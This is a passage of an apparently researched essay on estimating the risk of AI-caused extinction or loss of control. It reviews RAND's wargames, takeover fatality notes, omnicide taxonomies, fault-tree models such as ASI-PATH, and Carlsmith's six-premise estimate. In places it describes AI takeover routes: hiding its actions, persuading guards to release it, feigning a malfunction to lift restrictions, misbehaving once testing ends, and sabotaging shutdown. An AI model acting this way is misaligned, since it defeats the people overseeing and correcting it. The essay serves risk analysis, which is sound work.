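They were sceptical because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Even if only one person in a million survived, there would be about 8,000 people left, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

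The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch every warhead in the world. They could not rule out extinction by pandemic, though an AI would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They considered deliberately heating the planet, far beyond ordinary climate change, a true extinction threat. But their report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), adds that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

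RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer accepts that somebody could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He concludes that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to bring about, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety.

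The nuclear finding is the best supported of these because it depends on how many warheads exist and how widely people are scattered, and an attacker's intelligence changes neither in the short run. The general conclusion is less well supported because the team left two of its three threats at least partly open, and examining three threats cannot rule out a fourth. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since hardly any danger from a future technology could meet that standard. RAND also notes that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, so people could survive the attack and still die out later.

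### Taking control first and killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors seldom take power by killing all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time.

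This reply is strong because most of the obstacles RAND found are obstacles to a sudden attack. An AI that kills its maintenance workers in the first month will soon stop running, but one that can wait could keep them working until it had machines to replace them. It would also have decades to find remote communities, and less need to hide its actions from people who could no longer stop it.

Capable robots would remove the largest physical obstacle. In separate work, RAND warns that combining AGI with mobile, dexterous robots could create a "systemic vulnerability", because a single software update might put millions of machines already in use under a hostile AI's control. RAND also thinks that existing good practice, properly applied, could reduce the danger.

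The Dutch example shows that an invader can gain control with little effort, but the occupation ended after five years. An AI would have to keep control through a long period in which it still depended on people who might sabotage it, and it might also face rival AIs. On the other hand, the Netherlands had allies abroad and a conquered planet would not, so the comparison does not settle the matter. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. It also objects that RAND tried to predict the methods of something far cleverer than its researchers. That objection is a good reason to distrust a confident claim that humanity would survive losing control, but it is not evidence that humanity would go extinct.

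People would be much safer if they noticed the problem before an AI was in control. According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited by Axios, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control, so there is still time to prepare. But RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments have no common framework for responding, and that experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and what the best warning signs would be.

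RAND's case is therefore persuasive when applied to a fast attack by an AI that still needs people, but much less so when applied to a superintelligence with secure control and no deadline. For such a system, the main uncertainty is whether it would have any reason to kill everyone.

### Reasons to kill people and reasons to spare them

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes, and that there would be about a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the total is a guess, but his breakdown of it is useful.

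The largest part, a 15% chance of extinction, comes from industrial expansion. AIs seeking energy and materials might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart, killing people as a side effect. These AIs would not need the objective of causing extinction, the first item on RAND's list. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident covers three particular threats, which do not include industrial expansion destroying the human habitat.

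Another 5% or so comes from the takeover itself, since an AI might kill people to make victory more certain or power easier to keep. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to be more dangerous in this respect, because a very powerful one could win without killing many people. He gives only about 4% to AIs that actively want people dead or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Greenblatt's main reason for thinking that people might survive is that sparing them would be cheap. Keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and cost well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that cost. So might one that expected somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of at least this much motivation and a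 20% chance that it would not be enough, for example because competing AIs could not afford to slow down. The chance that a small motive exists and suffices is then

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly 70%.

A reader who commented on the notes accepted the basic argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% lowers the chance that such a motive protects people from the expansion to 0.12, so the chance that none does rises from about one in three to nearly nine in ten. Neither the 85% nor the 15% is based on data, and most of the disagreement about extinction after a takeover comes from different guesses about this one probability.

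The calculation also shows that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence could destroy humanity through indifference requires that indifference to be almost total. Training on human writing and human approval might leave a system with some slight regard for people, although it might equally leave a distorted version that nobody would welcome. Survival could also be grim. In his figures, Greenblatt counts people as alive even if they have lost almost everything else and live in a shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled away.

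### Human misuse

All of this assumes that the AI acts on its own initiative. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of cases. It defines omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sorts cases into five categories by who, if anyone, intends it. Each category has an illustrative story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | How far the killing goes |
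|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines displace people from work, politics and farmland | Most of the remaining people die |
| States | Automated defences turn border clashes into a world war | Almost everyone dies |
| Institutions | A robotics company in a war with governments uses a biological weapon | Most people die |
| Individuals | Small groups that want everyone dead plan attacks with AI help | Most or all people die |
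| AI itself | Two AI systems seize power and later stop needing people | The systems consume the biosphere, including the last people |

The classification is exhaustive because either nobody intended to kill or the intention belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. This makes it a good checklist, but it does not show that any of the categories is likely, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities.

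The stories also give less support to extinction than to mass death. Only the last one describes the deaths of the final survivors, and in that story the AIs take control first, much as the Observatory describes. In the others, "most" or "almost all" people die, which satisfies the definition of omnicide but could leave hundreds of thousands of people alive. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because it involves no killing, but a full assessment of extinction would have to include it.

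The classification is more useful for showing how much could go wrong with AI that does what it is told. In the stories about states, companies and individuals, people supply the intention to kill, so an obedient system offers no protection. The AI would also have to meet fewer of RAND's requirements on its own, since human attackers can provide the objective and much of the physical access.

Few human attackers would want extinction, though. The states and the company in these stories want to win a conflict, and the deaths go far beyond what they planned. Critch and Tsimerman still call these deaths intentional, by analogy with the legal rule that someone who kills bystanders while trying to murder one person has murdered the bystanders too. Only the small groups in the fourth story want everyone dead. They would face the same obstacle that RAND identified, isolated communities, and would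 be unlikely to control the world for long enough to search for survivors. Misuse may therefore more plausibly lead to a recoverable catastrophe than to extinction.

### Gradual displacement

In the story where nobody intends to kill, there is no attack and no obvious moment to shut the machines down. Companies hand their correspondence to language models, and robots take over most of the remaining work. Some countries give robots legal rights, and voters come to prefer AI politicians, who at first improve the economy. People become a minority of both consumers and voters. Landowners then replace crops with more profitable solar panels for machines, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years.

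The early steps are easy to imagine, but the last is much harder. An economy that productive could feed everybody at trivial cost, so people would starve only if they had lost the power to demand food. The story depends on machines becoming voters and owners, which legislatures could refuse to allow. If people kept the vote and the ownership of the machines, the same automation might make them rich without their having to work.

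Displacement could also stop well short of starvation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on a gradual loss of control in which people become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". People could be disempowered in this way while living longer and more comfortably than they do now.

Sienicki and Sienicki explain how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A hospital or a bank might keep the legal right to switch off its AI long after losing the staff and skills to work without it. Each decision to delegate could be sensible, but together they could become impossible to reverse. They stress that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People who can still replace a system, challenge its decisions and change the rules have kept their influence, however much work they have handed over. The loss would be permanent only if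 all of these options disappeared and stayed out of reach.

### Counting the outcomes together

Because disempowerment needs no disaster, an analyst who looks only at disasters will underestimate existential risk. Sienicki and Sienicki express the total as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

They supply no figures, so the ones here are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, a 10% chance that such a catastrophe ends in permanent loss, and a 3% chance of permanent loss by the gradual route, without a catastrophe. The total chance of permanent loss is then 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.03, or 5%, more than half of which comes from the gradual route.

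A safety measure that reduces overall risk can look harmful if it is judged only by the odds of recovery after a catastrophe. If better emergency planning halved the chance of catastrophe to 10%, mostly by preventing the milder cases, 15% of the remaining catastrophes might end in permanent loss. The first term of the formula would still fall from 2% to 1.5%. The world would be safer, even though any catastrophe that did occur would be more likely to be permanent.

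Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that researchers can already study several mechanisms of severe harm, such as failures that spread through connected infrastructure, but that the step from severe harm to a permanent outcome remains speculative. Their analysis supports this conclusion well, largely because the conclusion is modest. Their formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it cannot show whether extinction is likely.

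They suggest measuring smaller things instead, such as how often monitors detect a dangerous action in time and how often people then stop it. Researchers could collect these figures from today's agents. Recovery after severe disruption is harder to study. An organisation that restores its systems after a local failure usually has help from suppliers, emergency services and a functioning government, and a civilisation-wide catastrophe could remove that support.

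## Mapping the paths to catastrophe with fault trees and event trees

Sienicki and Sienicki's formula uses a single probability for catastrophe, but a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe only if several things went wrong together. Safety engineers use fault trees and event trees to separate such events, study each one, and then combine their probabilities.

A fault tree starts with the accident, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Logic gates join the causes. An AND gate requires every cause to occur, while an OR gate requires at least one. For example, a hospital loses power if the mains supply fails AND the backup generator fails, and the generator fails if its tank is empty OR its starter motor is broken.

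An event tree works forwards from a starting event, with a branch for each way things could turn out. Suppose an AI agent reaches the internet without permission. In this invented example, monitors have an 80% chance of noticing, and staff who are alerted have a 90% chance of stopping the agent in time. Multiplying along the branches gives a 72% chance that staff stop the agent, an 8% chance that they act too late, and a 20% chance that nobody notices.

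A bowtie diagram places the accident in the middle, with a fault tree of its possible causes on the left and an event tree of its possible consequences on the right.

### Origins in nuclear safety

Engineers wanted to know the probability of a reactor disaster long before they could calculate it. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes a 1953 attempt to estimate it at General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford. The company's statistics director proposed estimating the chance of each small malfunction or mistake in a chain leading to disaster, then combining them. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

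The nuclear industry adopted fault trees in the 1960s from aerospace, where engineers had used them on the Minuteman missile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scale assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which covered commercial power reactors. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident in any one year was one in five billion. It described its accident probabilities as uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction.

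After an outside review in 1978, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. The same reviewers still wanted the agency to use fault and event trees more widely, according to the record for the NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook*. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the study later regained its credibility because it had identified weaknesses that led to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

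The trees had therefore been more useful for finding weak points than for determining the total risk. They can also reveal dangers that examining components one at a time would miss. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns that severe accidents can arise from a combination of common and nearly harmless events.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH. Its top event is that a superintelligence seizes control from humanity and causes a major global catastrophe. They assume that losing control is not a catastrophe in itself, though they accept that others may disagree. The tree therefore excludes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control but lives comfortably.

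The top event occurs only if the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world) and then acts unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions. All six are joined by AND gates, so the catastrophe cannot happen if even one is missing.

| Condition | What could prevent it | Interventions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving AI can become superintelligent | Physical limits or limits on human ability | None |
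| People build a "seed AI" able to improve itself | Developers fail, or stop | Review boards |
| Containment fails | Limits on self-improvement, or on the finished system, work | Review boards, human enhancement, confinement, enforcement |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Developers succeed | Safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | Great intelligence leads it to cooperate | None |
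| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | Another agent makes unsafe action too costly | None |

Review boards could reject risky projects or direct money away from them. Human enhancement, for instance through brain-computer interfaces, might help people keep up with an improving AI. Confinement builds restrictions into the system itself, such as allowing it only to answer questions, while enforcement relies on other AIs to hold it back. Barrett and Baum offer these links as illustrations, so a blank does not mean nothing could be done. Still, no policy can change whether superintelligence is possible, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be impossible to deter.

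The tree divides further below the six conditions. People might make a seed AI by emulating a whole human brain, which requires scanning the brain, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model. They might instead use a new design, such as human-level AGI, a partial imitation of the brain, or a specialist system that is worse than people at most things but very good at programming and AI research. The specialist system seems closest to the models of 2026, which can translate huge programs but still struggle with office work.

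Containment could work at two stages. People could limit the AI's self-improvement during a "soft takeoff", which would be gradual enough for them to respond, but a "hard takeoff" would happen too fast for them to intervene. They could also try to contain the finished superintelligence, but it might persuade its guards to release it or pretend to malfunction so that somebody turns off the restrictions.

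The largest part of the tree covers safe goals. Developers might try to prove mathematically, before launch, that a system's goals will remain safe, or they might shape its goals through training as it improves. Either approach can fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the program contains an error or an adversary interferes. Barrett and Baum also add catch-all boxes and separate failures before takeoff from failures during it, which brings the lowest level to 30 boxes.

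Barrett and Baum also list four kinds of measure that developers could build in before launch: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later correction, and anything else that might help. They do not know whether one would be enough or whether a safe system needs all four, so they label the gate "AND/OR?".

They left every probability blank because many of the quantities were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have required much more research. They thought the tree could still show what to monitor and where people might intervene.

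### Putting numbers on the gates

The arithmetic is simple if the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), or 1 − Π(1 − p) for short

The OR formula is one minus the chance that none of the events happens. If one route to a seed AI has a 50% chance of success and another has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 70%.

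Choosing the wrong gate can matter more than a poor estimate. Suppose that each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough for safety, the system is unsafe only when all four fail, and the probability of that is about 6%. If the system needs all four, the probability that it is unsafe rises to about 94%.

The containment branch has a similar problem. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either stage fails, and then that it fails only if both do. Requiring both failures makes more sense, since an AI that never becomes superintelligent does not need superintelligence containment. If each stage has a 50% chance of failing, containment fails 25% of the time when both failures are required and 75% of the time when either is enough.

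Here is an invented example for the whole tree. Superintelligence is possible with probability 0.95, people build it with probability 0.7, and containment fails with probability 0.5. Human attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.3, the AI does not make its own goals safe with probability 0.9, and nothing deters it with probability 0.9. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

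0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.081, or 8.1%.

But one cause could produce both a containment failure and a goal failure. For example, a developer in a hurry might skimp on both safeguards. Suppose attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.6 once containment has failed. Replacing 0.3 with 0.6 doubles the answer to about 16.2%.

The risk can double even if neither safeguard becomes less reliable overall. Containment could still fail half the time, with goals unsafe in 60% of those cases and never otherwise. Goals would then still be unsafe 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), but containment would fail every time they were, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An analyst who tested each safeguard separately could measure both failure rates perfectly and still get the risk wrong by a factor of two.

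In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) used illustrative numbers in ASI-PATH to compare Bostrom's arguments with those of AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who is more optimistic that people can recognise bad goals early and teach an AI good ones. They set the probabilities of three of the six conditions to 1 and chose values for the rest to represent each man's position.

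| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues weighted the arguments by their own judgement and got about 0.25. They warn that some inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and that setting the chance of building a seed AI to 1 probably makes the result too high. The comparison is more useful for locating the disagreement. Most of the fivefold gap comes from the two conditions about goals, so research on containment alone could not resolve it.

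In the same model, one safety measure can weaken another. Strict confinement should make escape less likely, but an AI cut off from people may have less opportunity to learn what they value. If confinement lowered the chance of a containment failure from 0.5 to 0.3 but raised the chance of a goal failure from 0.3 to 0.5, the product would stay at 0.15 and confinement would not have reduced the risk. Bostrom favours isolating an AI project, while Goertzel favours an open one. As a possible compromise, Baum and colleagues suggest giving the confined system a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection.

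### The race between safety measures and superintelligence

A fault tree like this one doesn't show when events happen. To model the race that Barrett and Baum describe, an analyst needs the probability of superintelligence and of adequate safety measures at different times. Barrett and Baum suggest an event tree with a branch for each year in which a decisive breakthrough might occur. Forecasters can extrapolate from steady improvements in hardware, but they may have no warning of a sudden insight.

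If superintelligence always leads to catastrophe when safety measures are not ready, and never does when they are, the risk is

Σ P(superintelligence arrives in period t) × P(safety measures are not ready by t).

Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in the 2030s, 40% in the 2040s and 30% in the 2050s, and the chance that safety measures are not ready is 80%, 50% and 20% in those decades. The total risk that it arrives before they are ready is 0.24 + 0.20 + 0.06, or 50%. If arrival is delayed by ten years in every case, and the chance of being unready falls to 10% in the 2060s, the risk drops to 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.03, or 26%. In this invented example, safety work continues at the same pace during the delay, but it might slow if researchers need advanced systems to study.

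Delay could also make containment harder. ASI-PATH draws on the argument that a seed AI built earlier would run on weaker hardware and so improve more slowly, giving people more time to respond. But they would have had less time to make its goals safe. The arrival date can therefore affect two of the six conditions in opposite ways, and delay helps only if the improvement in goal safety outweighs the loss in containment.

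### A bowtie with every number filled in

A quantitative assessment posted in June 2026 used a bowtie diagram to estimate the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats: rapid self-improvement, power-seeking, deception, goals that nobody can correct, sabotage of the off switch, and malicious use. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers, such as isolated test environments, monitoring or international rules. The right side shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to extinction, with further barriers that might limit the damage.

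The calculation multiplies the probability of each threat by the chance that all of its barriers fail. For deception, this is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45, or 2.7%. Adding the results for all six threats gives the chance of losing control. The assessment then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

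This result largely restates the inputs. Multiplying and adding the central values by hand gives 12.4%, so the simulation mainly contributed the range. The range is narrow because the simulation drew each input independently, so a high value for one usually offset a low value for another. Setting every input to the bottom of its stated range would give about 4%, and setting every input to the top would give about 30%. Errors in judging AI may well run in the same direction, since someone too optimistic about monitoring is likely to be too optimistic about shutdown as well.

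The inputs came from books, surveys and reports about AI risk, but those sources seldom contain the numbers needed for the bowtie. According to the appendix, the analysts inferred the values for many barriers without a direct quotation to support them. Some threat probabilities are based partly on existing estimates of the overall risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten and the median of 5% from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. This is part of the reason the final result agrees with expert opinion.

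The model also leaves out the common causes of failure most likely to matter. It treats the threats as mutually exclusive, though a deceptive system might also seek power and disable its off switch. It treats barrier failures as independent, but lists the same alignment techniques as a barrier against three different threats. If those techniques do not work on a superintelligence, all three barriers fail at once.

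The assessment reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale and interprets it as the harm to expect once people have lost control. But its formula already multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds six consequences that can occur together. The low score is therefore not evidence that emergency measures would work after a loss of control.

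Its sensitivity analysis is more informative. Varying the threats' starting probabilities across their ranges changed the result by 36 to 40%, while varying the reliability of alignment techniques changed it by about 10%. An analyst with limited time should therefore examine the threat probabilities first, although they are probably the hardest inputs to measure.

### Missing branches, feedback and opponents

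The General Electric team struggled to imagine every path to failure, and the problem is worse for AI because a general system can fail in more ways than a reactor. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous but not that it is safe. ASI-PATH, for instance, focuses on a self-improving AI that takes control, so it leaves out most human misuse and gradual displacement. Analysts can add a box marked "other" for missing scenarios, but this gives them no basis for choosing its probability.

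Dependence between inputs becomes harder to manage as a tree grows, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Engineers have methods for analysing common causes of failure, which Ruijters and Stoelinga include in their survey of more than 150 papers on fault trees. These methods are easiest to apply when engineers know what the components share, such as a power supply, but with a superintelligence the shared weakness might be a mistaken idea that nobody has recognised.

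A standard fault tree also has no loops, so it can't show how people's responses to events change later risks. A company might strengthen its monitoring after a frightening failure, or cut the monitoring budget after several quiet years. Either response changes the probability of the next failure. Jackson and colleagues say that analysts can build such changes into a model, but only by adding many more uncertain inputs. Analysts could instead keep the model simple and revise it often, but that requires money and staff that the field does not have.

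A barrier's failure rate is also harder to estimate when the opponent is intelligent. Unlike a worn valve, a capable AI might wait until testing ends before it misbehaves, and current models can already sometimes tell when they are being tested. The AI can also learn which attempts succeed and repeat them, so a barrier that stops 99 of 100 attempts in testing may stop far fewer in use. Defenders can learn too, so the failure rate might also fall. Because the rate can change in either direction, an analyst should not treat a test result as a permanent property of the barrier.

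### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent some of the dependence between events that a simple fault tree misses. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The analyst can add a shared cause and update the other probabilities when evidence about that cause arrives.

Return to the example that gave 8.1%, and add a 50% chance that the developer is rushing. If so, containment fails with probability 0.8 and attempts at safe goals fail with probability 0.5. Otherwise the figures are 0.2 and 0.1. Given the developer's pace, the two failures are independent. Overall, containment still fails half the time and attempts at safe goals still fail 30% of the time, but the chance that both fail is now

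0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.21,

compared with 0.15 under independence. The chance of catastrophe becomes about 11.3%.

The network also shows how useful an inspection could be. The estimate rises to about 21.5% if inspectors find that the developer is rushing and falls to about 1.1% if they find that it is not. The original tree gave 8.1% in both cases, so it would not have helped a regulator decide whether to intervene.

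In a Bayesian network, however, an event with ten possible causes, each simply present or absent, needs a table with 1,024 entries, and experts may have no good evidence for most of them. An ordinary Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it can represent feedback only if the analyst adds separate events for successive periods. And it cannot identify causes that nobody thought to include.

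For these reasons, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give very different estimates of the total damage but both rank one safety measure above another. A company or government choosing between those measures could reasonably rely on the ranking without settling the total. But a regulator that has set a maximum acceptable risk would need to know whether the total exceeds that limit.

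## Estimating a probability by multiplying steps

Barrett and Baum left every probability in their fault tree blank. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote out the argument for loss of control as six premises, guessed a probability for each, and multiplied them to get about 5%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

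Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He excludes human misuse of AI. The systems he considers, which he calls APS systems, outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or hacking, make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. These criteria set a lower bar than superintelligence, because a system could meet them while being poor at many other things.

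| Step | Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
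| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps are related. But conditional probabilities like these are hard to estimate. To estimate the probability of disempowerment, for example, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and ask what people there would do next.

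He took his feasibility figure from his own forecast of AI progress. He was unsure about incentives because collections of specialised programs might do most of the valuable work, without any single system that plans and understands its situation. He found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. It seemed very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually meet, and he expected testing to expose many faults before release.

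A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large, and Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first as warnings. He still thought a high-impact failure was more likely than not at that point, because some developers would be careless and others would feel pressure to keep up with them.

Carlsmith wanted readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using low or high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He also suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

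In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, but Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could find no new figures for the separate steps. Carlsmith gives a hint in his replies, included in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he writes that he had been thinking of revising the disempowerment step, since a world that suffers a trillion dollars of damage may well be unable to stop the systems responsible. For a change in that step alone to bring the total to 10%, it would have to rise from 40% to about 78%.

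### The same formula with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, expected slower progress than Carlsmith did and thought developers might find it easy to select against power-seeking. Soares expected developers to fail at alignment and society to waste any warning it got.

| Step | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Soares |
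|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% | 40% | 90% |
| High-impact failure | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| Disempowerment | 30% | 40% | 95% |
| Catastrophe | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 0.4% | 5.1% | 69% |

Soares's product is about 170 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 6 in that gap, disempowerment for 3.2, feasibility for 2.8, and the other three steps together for another 3.2. Substituting the two reviewers' figures into Carlsmith's estimate one step at a time moves his total between 1.9% and 11.6% for alignment difficulty, and between 3.9% and 12.2% for disempowerment. The catastrophe step raises the deepest philosophical questions but moves the total only between 4.1% and 5.4%.

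Changing the probability of a single step could multiply Carlsmith's 5% by at most 2.5, because his lowest figures are 40% and a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it could also bring the result close to zero. The philosopher David Thorstad, another reviewer, put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%, which gave him an overall estimate of 0.00002%.

Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the terms. Soares used a broader definition of a dangerous system than Carlsmith's. *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, describes a workshop whose participants found several of the steps ambiguous. A trillion dollars of damage is an odd milestone for a takeover that works through quiet manipulation. Alignment could also be hard in Carlsmith's sense while some careful developers succeed at it,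 and their systems might then help defend everyone else. Anyone estimating the later steps has to average over scenarios with and without such defenders.

### Counting the ways to survive

A sceptic can dismiss Carlsmith's conclusion by finding one doubtful step. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to shift the burden by asking sceptics how humanity will survive. They describe four ways:

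- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If s is the chance that a story holds once the stories before it have failed, then

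P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄).

Cappelen and his co-authors do not commit themselves to one set of values. They work out the result for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
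| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's figures because every story faces a serious obstacle. A technical plateau has to hold despite enormous investment and rule out danger from millions of human-level systems as well as from superintelligence. A ban requires rivals in a race to stop together. Alignment has to last despite competition for resources and AI systems' likely resistance to human control. Oversight has to be nearly perfect for a very long time.

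The argument is most persuasive as a test of how confident an optimist has to be. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 50%, and wants the risk of destruction to stay below 5%, must be more than 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work if both plateaus fail. Many people who call the risk negligible have probably never considered whether they are that sure.

However, the results cover a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with Carlsmith's 5%. If oversight leaves a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, the total chance is about 4% over the 44 years to 2070 and about 63% over a thousand years. The philosophers also define destruction broadly, to include near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy, and they count destruction caused by terrorists' misuse, which Carlsmith leaves out.

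Making one story more likely can make another less likely. Cappelen and his co-authors think a frightening accident is one of the likelier routes to a ban. Safety technology that prevents the accident saves lives at the time, but it may also remove the reason for a ban, and a later system might defeat the same technology. Better oversight could therefore make a cultural plateau less likely. An analyst can account for this by choosing conditional probabilities carefully, but not by estimating each story separately.

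### Whether the number of steps decides the answer

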